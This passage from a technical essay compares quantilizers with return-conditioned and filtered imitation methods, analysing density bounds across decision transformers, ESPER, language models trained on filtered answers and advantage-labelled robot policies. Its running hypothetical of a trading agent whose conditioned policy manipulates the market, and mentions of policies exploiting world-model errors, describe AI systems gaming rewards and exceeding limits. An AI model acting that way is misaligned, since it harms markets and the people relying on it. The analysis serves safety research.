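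Some of the close matches also don't show whether the two methods select the same behavior, because selection made no difference to the score. For a running robot recorded at a fixed, middling level of skill, imitating every top fraction from 10% to 100% gave a score of about 43, and so did the decision transformer.

The Atari gap isn't good evidence against the equivalence either. In Breakout, imitating the top 10% of the data scored 28.5, compared with 138.9 for imitating all of it. An exact quantilizer never scores below its base distribution, so the student, which had only 50,000 time steps to learn from, had clearly failed to learn the quantilizer's behavior. The decision transformer's targets also didn't correspond to a top 10% event, since some were far above any return in the data.

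The key-and-door task described earlier matches the theory most closely, since a target return of 1 and imitation of the successes condition on the same event. Trained on 1,000 random episodes, about 31 of them successful, the decision transformer succeeded in 71.8% of attempts and imitation of the successes in 69.9%. With 10,000 episodes, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. If the rooms are deterministic and the start is fixed, exact versions of both methods would always succeed. The two success rates rose together toward that predicted 100% as the data grew, as the equivalence implies, but they don't show whether the two policies took the same routes.

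Chen and colleagues also varied the target return. The achieved return followed the target on every task, almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the simulated robots. An operator who draws targets from the top fraction of recorded returns, as in the previous section, needs this kind of control. But a policy could hit every target and still produce the wrong mixture of trajectories at each one.

### Learning from N episodes or from qN

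Brandfonbrener and colleagues explained the data advantage theoretically in 2022. They proved nearly the same performance bound for top-fraction imitation as for return conditioning, with two differences. Top-fraction imitation learns from only qN of the N episodes. It also requires the base distribution to reach the cut-off often enough from every state, whereas return conditioning requires it to achieve the target return exactly, which can be much rarer when returns are finely graded.

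Because of the fourth root in the bound, discarding 90% of the episodes multiplies the data-dependent term by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, and discarding 99% multiplies it by about 3.2. The method performs worst when only a tiny fraction of the episodes are good, which can happen in long tasks.

Return conditioning uses more data than top-fraction imitation but also has more to learn. It must predict what people do at every level of return, while top-fraction imitation learns one policy. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies the model can represent, divided by the number of episodes. At q = 0.1, the advantage of the extra data disappears if return conditioning needs a logarithm ten times as large, other things being equal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore expect return conditioning to do better when poor episodes still contain useful information about how to act,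 as when a badly played Breakout game shows how the ball bounces.

They tested the limits of return conditioning with a point moving around a plane. The recorded behavior was a random walk that drifted toward the top right, and the goal region was in the center. They kept the movements the same and changed only the reward:

- **Ring of fire:** 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.
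- **Sparse:** 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- **Dense:** 1 in the goal region, falling off gradually with distance.

With the ring of fire, neither of two return-conditioned methods learned to earn a positive return. The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, and hardly any recorded episode has a positive return. The sparse reward was also difficult, but less so. With the dense reward, return conditioning performed well, but implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of individual actions, did better.

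A quantilizer would often have the same trouble with the ring of fire. A walk that never approaches the center returns 0, which is better than the return of most walks that reach the goal. The top tenth may therefore be mostly walks that stayed away, and an exact 0.1-quantilizer would stay away too. Because the environment is deterministic, the failure comes from the base distribution and isn't evidence against the equivalence.

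Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods based on estimated action values mostly beat both imitation and return conditioning on four D4RL datasets. The gap was widest in mazes, where a simulated ant must join parts of different recorded routes. Return conditioning did well on human demonstrations of pen handling, which were good but not optimal. The decision transformer beat implicit Q-learning on these demonstrations, perhaps because the transformer uses the history.

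The maze result is a disadvantage for someone who wants the highest score, but it is partly a consequence of the density bound that a quantilizer must satisfy. If the base distribution would produce the joined route once in a million attempts, a policy that always takes it makes that route a million times as likely, and the density bound limits such increases.

### Newer comparisons in robotics

The results above date from 2019 to 2022. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the comparison in a setting closer to the theory, where all reward comes at the end of an episode. The target then stays the same at every step, so the decision transformer always conditions on the return of the whole episode.

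In nine D4RL datasets, they moved each episode's total reward to its last step and kept the top 10% of episodes for imitation. On two simulated robot arm tasks, lifting a cube and putting objects in containers, they imitated only the successes. Finally, they trained a decision transformer on the selected episodes alone.

| Method | D4RL, average score | Robot arm, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 38.7 | 0.45 |
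| Decision transformer, all data | 75.4 | 0.86 |
| Top-fraction imitation, simple network | 78.2 | 0.89 |
| Decision transformer, top fraction only | 72.9 | 0.91 |

Top-fraction imitation beat the ordinary decision transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. Omori and colleagues conclude that the decision transformer isn't preferable when rewards are sparse. They also argue informally that the scores should be similar, because with a single reward at the end, the return only indicates which episodes were good, so the model should end up with a policy like the one learned from the good episodes alone.

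The scores in their table are also limited evidence for comparing filtering with conditioning. Top-fraction imitation and the last decision transformer learned from the same selected episodes, so they would behave identically if both learned perfectly. They differ by 5.3 points on D4RL, almost twice the 2.8-point gap between top-fraction imitation and ordinary return conditioning, so changing the network and its training affected the score more than switching from filtering to conditioning. On D4RL, the decision transformer also did better with all the data than with the top tenth, so it seems to have learned something useful from the poorer episodes.

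The robot-arm figures show that even plain imitation can depart from the base distribution. The records contain 244 successes in 1,500 lifting attempts (16%) and 716 in 3,900 attempts at the other task (18%). An exact copy of this behavior would succeed at the same rates, but the imitators succeeded about 45% of the time. The paper reports the best evaluation during training, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may come from the network smoothing out random movements by the agents that produced the records. A density bound calculated from the records therefore doesn't automatically apply to these policies.

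Conditioning on high returns may improve little on plain imitation when the recorded behavior is already good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a pricing simulation with random demand in which a small return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible revenue, plain imitation earned 96.8% and a decision transformer earned 96.3%.

Some newer robot policies condition directly on a threshold event. *ALIGN* (2026) describes two systems built on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One converts differences between learned scores into positive and negative labels. The other predicts which of two pieces of behavior makes better progress at a given stage of the task, then applies a threshold to get a yes-or-no label.

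These labels apply to pieces of an episode, which matters for safety. Suppose half of all pieces in the records count as positive, and an operator requests positive behavior throughout an episode of 20 pieces. If the labels are independent, the request selects about one recorded episode in a million. The limit on hidden cost is then about a million times the demonstrators' own, even though each piece only has to be in the better half.

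### Language models trained on filtered answers

Top-fraction imitation is now most widely used with language models. A model writes several answers to each problem, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) traces such methods from 2023 onward, some of which repeat the cycle a few times. Because text generation is deterministic in the relevant sense, a model that imitates the correct answers perfectly is a quantilizer of the original model, with q equal to the original model's success rate on each problem.

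A second round with the same correctness check would not change a perfect student, so if the second round helps, the first student must have been inexact. Each further round then starts from that student's mistakes as well as its successes, and the original density bound no longer applies to the result.

The filtered data also gives easy problems more weight. *Is it RL or Data?* notes that the number of training answers per problem is proportional to the base model's success rate. A problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes 18 times as many answers as one it solves 5% of the time. This wouldn't affect a perfect student's answers to either problem, but a student with limited capacity will fit the easy problem better than the hard one, where the quantilizer has to differ most from the base model.

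*Is it RL or Data?* compares this kind of filtering with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. It cites an argument that, under common modeling assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated training on filtered answers. The version of filtered training tested to support that argument used both correct and incorrect answers and performed about as well as GRPO. Similar performance doesn't establish that the policies are similar. Because GRPO generates new answers from the current model, its base distribution also changes during training.

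### Language models trained on labeled text

Developers can label poor text instead of discarding it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes how Korbak and colleagues (2023) put a reward model's score in front of each training text. Prompting the trained model with a high score then produced text that people preferred.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to general ability. An existing language model rated each document on a five-level scale from "low" to "high", and a new model trained on the documents with these labels in front. "High" is the top level, so requesting it conditions on a threshold event, and q is the share of documents with that label. During pretraining the model learns to predict the label as well as the text, so its probability for "high" estimates q.

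A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch this way, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. Only the mathematics and code in that run had labels. In another experiment, which continued training an existing model, the model trained with labels performed about as well as an ordinary model when given no label. So the improvement came from conditioning and not simply from better training, and the unconditioned model went back to something like its base behavior.

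These benchmarks measure something other than the rating the model conditions on, much as Carey's true rewards differed from the given scores. The rating was usually a fairly good guide to benchmark performance, but in one late-stage run, labeling raised the score on one programming test by 10.3 points and lowered it on another by 4.7. In a related experiment that used written critiques instead of labels, the score on the second test also fell. Cui and colleagues attributed this loss to a rating scheme that was designed for general writing and didn't capture whether code was correct.

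Unlike filtering, labeling keeps the poorer text for the model to learn from, and some evidence suggests that discarding this text can hurt performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies pretraining when data is scarce and finds that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered data works best. This fits the comparison between N and qN episodes, and it helps explain why top-fraction imitation could do so well on D4RL. A tenth of a million robot steps was enough for a small network, but a large language model can exhaust a tenth of its text and start repeating it. For such a model, labeling everything and conditioning on the top level may approximate the quantilizer better than filtering would, if someone supplies the label whenever the model is used.

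## Conditioning on expected results instead of lucky ones

Return conditioning goes wrong when outcomes are random because the label on each record includes the luck of that attempt. Suppose the designers instead label each recorded action a with its expected utility U(a) and train the model to predict actions from this label. Given the action, the threshold event "U(a) is at least t" now has probability 1 or 0, however random the outcomes are. Bayes' rule therefore gives γ(a)/q above the threshold and zero below it, which is the q-quantilizer, with ties broken by the same coin as before. In the gamble between A and B, every record of A gets the label 10, including the jackpots, so conditioning on the top 5% of labels always selects B.

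The new label requires estimating each action's average result, U(a), and avoiding that estimate was part of the appeal of conditioning. Someone who can estimate U(a) could also sample actions from the base model and quantilize them directly. With labeled records, that work happens during training instead of at each use.

### Errors that selection favors

Errors in the estimates don't violate the density bound for a single decision. Selecting a fraction q by any label, even a random one, makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. However, the errors reduce expected utility, because an action with an overestimated average is more likely to clear the threshold.

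Rare actions benefit most from errors in the estimates. Suppose every action has a true average outcome of 50, and single outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Common actions, which together have 90% of the base probability, appear 100 times each in the records, so their estimated averages are typically off by about 1. Rare actions, which have the other 10%, appear once each, so their estimates are typically off by about 10. Conditioning on the top 5% of estimates then selects a rare action 82% of the time. The estimates for the selected actions average about 58, but the true average is still 50.

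A learned simulator can cause a similar problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit a world model's errors to get inflated return estimates.

### Which targets a policy can reproduce

Over several steps, the label has to describe a whole trajectory. Theorem 2.1 of *You Can't Count on Luck* concerns which labels a policy can safely condition on. It assumes an exact policy that sees the whole history, and it calls a target z consistently achievable if the policy reaches it in every attempt. The theorem states that this happens exactly when, at every step,

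P(next state | history, action, label z) = P(next state | history, action).

Each of the environment's possible draws must be as frequent among the records with label z as among all records. The success label violates this condition for the trader from the earlier section, because the market rises in 10% of all attempts but in 99.1% of the successful ones.

To prove one direction, we write a trajectory's probability under the policy as the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The action probabilities are conditional on z by construction, and the equation lets us condition the transition probabilities on z too. The product is then the trajectory's probability among the records labeled z, all of which reached the target.

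The other direction is false as printed, and the trader is a counterexample. Success and the market are strongly correlated in the records, yet the trader's conditioned policy meets its target in every attempt by manipulating whenever the market falls. The last step of the printed proof applies a fact about the policy's own trajectories to the records. The equation instead characterizes a stronger property, that the policy produces whole trajectories in the same proportions as the records with that label.

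A quantilizer needs this stronger property. By Bayes' rule, the left side of the equation divided by the right side is the luck L defined earlier, so the equation requires every draw to have a luck of 1. The factor 1/(q·L₁·L₂·…) then reduces to 1/q, and the density bound again holds for whole trajectories, with q equal to the base probability of the label.

The theorem requires a policy with memory. An earlier version allowed policies that see only the current state, until *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. In it, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and one label covers the sequences 00 and 11. A memoryless policy conditioned on that label still produces 01 or 10 half the time. The paper also proves that a memoryless policy can achieve the right average return with suitable labels, but this doesn't protect against a harm that only the sequence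 01 causes.

### The gambling task

*You Can't Count on Luck* illustrates the problem with a single choice among three actions, each of which makes up a third of the records. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time and averages −2.5, and the third averages −5. Among the records with a reward of 1, two thirds contain the first action and one third contain the second. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, however much data it has.

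Conditioning on a reward of 1 fails to single out the best action, but it still quantilizes. A reward of 1 has probability 0.5 in the records. The sure action fills only a third of the records, so a 0.5-quantilizer also takes it two thirds of the time and takes the second action otherwise. Labeling each action with its average reward helps here by making q smaller. The label 1 then covers a third of the records, and conditioning on it gives the 1/3-quantilizer, which always takes the sure action.

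### How ESPER removes luck from the label

The paper's method, ESPER, extends average labels to longer tasks in three phases:

1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters, while a second network learns to predict each next state from the action, the cluster and what came before. Training pushes the first network to make this prediction worse and to make the recorded actions easier to predict. Without the second aim, it could simply put everything in one cluster.
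2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A decision transformer trains on the records, with these averages in place of the achieved returns.

The paper tests ESPER on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games come from a near-perfect player and half from one who only plays that column. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent earns a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The comparison includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions outside the data. The best possible average score is 1 in every task.

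| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful. According to the paper's text, return conditioning couldn't exceed 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24, so the true gap may be much wider than the table shows. On 2048, return conditioning scored the same with twenty times as much data. On the gambling task, the researchers found that agents did worse when their clusters helped the second network predict the next state, as one would expect if information about luck had leaked into the labels.

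With too many clusters, each might hold a single trajectory, and the cluster's average return would just be that trajectory's return, including any luck. In a deterministic environment this is harmless, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

### Selecting a fraction of behaviors

Removing luck from the clusters makes q meaningful again, but q can still be small. The trader's records contain two kinds of behavior, and the kind that includes manipulation after a fall has probability 0.001. When the market rises, the record doesn't show which kind of trader was at work, so the clustering network has to assign those trajectories at random, putting one in 1,000 with the manipulators, and the cluster then carries no information about the market.

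If an operator asks for the cluster with the highest average return, the policy manipulates in 90% of attempts, just as it did when conditioned on success. But q is now 0.001, so 1/q correctly gives the thousandfold increase. With success as the label, 1/q was only 9.9.

An operator who wants q = 0.1 can rank the clusters by average return and draw one from the top tenth before each attempt. The manipulating cluster is then drawn 1% of the time. The policy manipulates in 0.9% of attempts, ten times the human rate, and meets the target in 10.9%. Kosoy's method gave almost the same figures for this trader, but it needed the environment's transition probabilities.

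The bound holds in general. If the operator picks each cluster z with probability at most P(z)/q, then a trajectory τ has probability at most

Σ (P(z)/q)·P(τ|z) = γ(τ)/q,

where the sum runs over clusters. The result is a quantilizer whose "actions" are whole ways of behaving, as in Carey's formalism. Its usefulness depends on how well the clusters separate good behavior from bad.

*Dichotomy of Control* comes close to this procedure. Its policy conditions on a code that summarizes future behavior, and a training penalty removes any information the code carries about rewards or next states beyond what the history and action already give. Yang and colleagues give the policy the code rather than the average return because two very different behaviors can have the same average, and a policy given only the average would blend them.

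Choosing a code then requires also estimating each code's average return and how often it occurs. Before an episode, the program draws K codes at their estimated frequencies and uses the one with the highest estimated return. If the model is exact, this satisfies the density bound over whole trajectories with q = 1/K, by the earlier argument about keeping the best of several draws. With K = 10, the trader would again manipulate in about 0.9% of attempts.

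Yang and colleagues tested their method on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of a good action that is rare in the records. Return conditioning again chose each action about half the time, while their method came close to the best possible score whether the good action made up 10% or 50% of the records. In FrozenLake, a slippery grid, their method's advantage was largest when the recorded behavior was poor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't join good parts of different trajectories, but this is not much of a drawback for a quantilizer.

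### Critics and raised returns

Two other methods add value estimates to a decision transformer but leave luck in the label.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, work backward through each recorded trajectory and replace the return that followed a state with CQL's estimate of the achievable return whenever the estimate is higher. They do this to join good parts of different trajectories. In a small grid world with only poor trajectories, this raised the total reward from 15.9 for an ordinary decision transformer to 42.2.

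This relabeling can raise a label but never lower one, so a lucky jackpot keeps its high label. After a fall in the trader example, only the attempts with manipulation are labeled successful, so the conditioned policy still manipulates every time.

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the recorded returns unchanged and modifies the training loss. A separate network, the critic, estimates the mean and spread of the return after each action. The policy learns to imitate the recorded action, with an added penalty when the critic's estimate for the policy's own action differs from the requested return. The penalty can weigh a shortfall more heavily than an excess.

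The critic also has to evaluate actions missing from the recorded data, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may overestimate their value. The imitation term limits this risk, but the trained policy no longer follows Bayes' rule, so no value of q describes it. The policy scored a total of 741.5 on nine D4RL robot datasets, compared with 699.2 for their decision transformer. One dataset, recorded from a hopping robot of medium skill, accounted for 29.4 of the 42.3 extra points.

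| Method | What it conditions on | What it must estimate | Limit on any trajectory's increase, with exact estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | Average return of a cluster | Luck-free clusters and their average returns | 1/q, where q is the label's base probability |
| Dichotomy of Control | A code for future behavior | Luck-free codes, their frequencies and average returns | K |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | Achieved return, raised where an estimate is higher | Achievable return from each state | No fixed limit |
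| Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | Achieved return, with a critic's penalty in training | Mean and spread of returns, even for unrecorded actions | No fixed limit |

### Conditioning on a better-than-average action

A newer family of methods labels individual actions by their advantage. An action's advantage in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the base policy, minus the base policy's average return from that state. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) labels an action 1 if its advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise, then conditions on the label 1.

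They prove that this never lowers expected return if the advantages are exact. The label is a non-decreasing function of the action's expected return, so their covariance can't be negative, and the policy improves or stays the same in every state. This guarantee doesn't hold for a cut-off on raw outcomes.

In each state, the conditioned policy is an exact quantilizer: it keeps the better-than-average actions in their base proportions and drops the rest. Because the threshold is the average rather than a fixed fraction of the data, q is the total base probability of the actions it keeps. For the stock-market agent at the start, the average utility is about 3.7, and every action except keeping the cash is above it, so q = 0.6. If manipulating the market had a utility of 10,000 instead of 100, the average would rise to about 13.6, and only manipulation would be above it. The policy would then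 manipulate the market every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would manipulate it 1% of the time.

Frans and colleagues also let the operator strengthen the selection after training. Their policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. At each refinement, the program exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the label. In theory, a weight w on this difference gives action a in state s a probability proportional to

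γ(a|s)·P(label|s,a)^w.

For a yes-or-no label that depends only on the action and state, changing w should have no effect, since 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to a power. In practice, changing w improved the scores, so the trained networks weren't exact filters.

In another version, the label marks whether the policy reaches a goal, and no one has to estimate advantages. For a single decision, w = 3 has the same effect as three rounds of conditioning in Brun and Sun's formula and loosens the density bound by the same amount. In one task where a simulated robot moves a cube using camera images, raising w from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 13% to 37%.

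### Physical Intelligence's robots

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used advantage labels to train robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. One network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. A second network, the policy, trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each action. When the robot performs a task, the program supplies the positive label.

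Amin and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task, so that it counts as positive about 30% of the demonstration data in pretraining and about 40% of the robot's attempts in later training. For T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%.

However, the fraction applies to all of a task's data together, not to the actions available in one state. If 40% of the data is positive overall, the share might be 90% in one state and 1% in another, where the label could make an action 100 times as likely. In the trader example, manipulation after a fall has an advantage of 0.999 and every other action has −0.001, while after a rise every action has an advantage of zero. A top-tenth threshold over all these second decisions is therefore zero. After a fall, only manipulation meets it, so the policy manipulates every time. A separate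 top-tenth threshold after a fall would limit manipulation to 1% of falls, as before.

The labels also contain some luck. In later training, Amin and colleagues calculate an action's advantage from what happened over the next 50 steps, plus the estimated value of the state the robot reached, minus the estimated value of the state it started from. This averages out luck after the 50 steps but not during them. In pretraining, they use what happened over the rest of the episode, so the label includes all the later luck. Luck can therefore give a good action a negative label or a bad action a positive one, so the policy is only approximately a quantilizer, even within one state.

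Some actions get the positive label without passing the threshold. Amin and colleagues label every correction by a human operator as positive because they assume experts correct well. They also label all demonstrations positive when they first adapt the policy to a task.

None of this gives a quantilizer over whole trajectories, because the limits for separate decisions multiply. If 40% of the actions are positive in every state, each decision can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 2.5, so 200 decisions can raise a trajectory's probability by a factor of up to about 10⁸⁰. The actual increase may be far smaller, but Amin and colleagues measured speed and success, not how far the policy moved from its data.

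Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter shirt-folding test, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts each. The researchers also tried amplifying the label as Frans and colleagues do, but high weights could push the robot into overly aggressive motions, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

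Each round starts from the pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found helped avoid drift. The training data still accumulates the robot's own attempts, so any density bound is not relative to human behavior alone, as with the online decision transformer.
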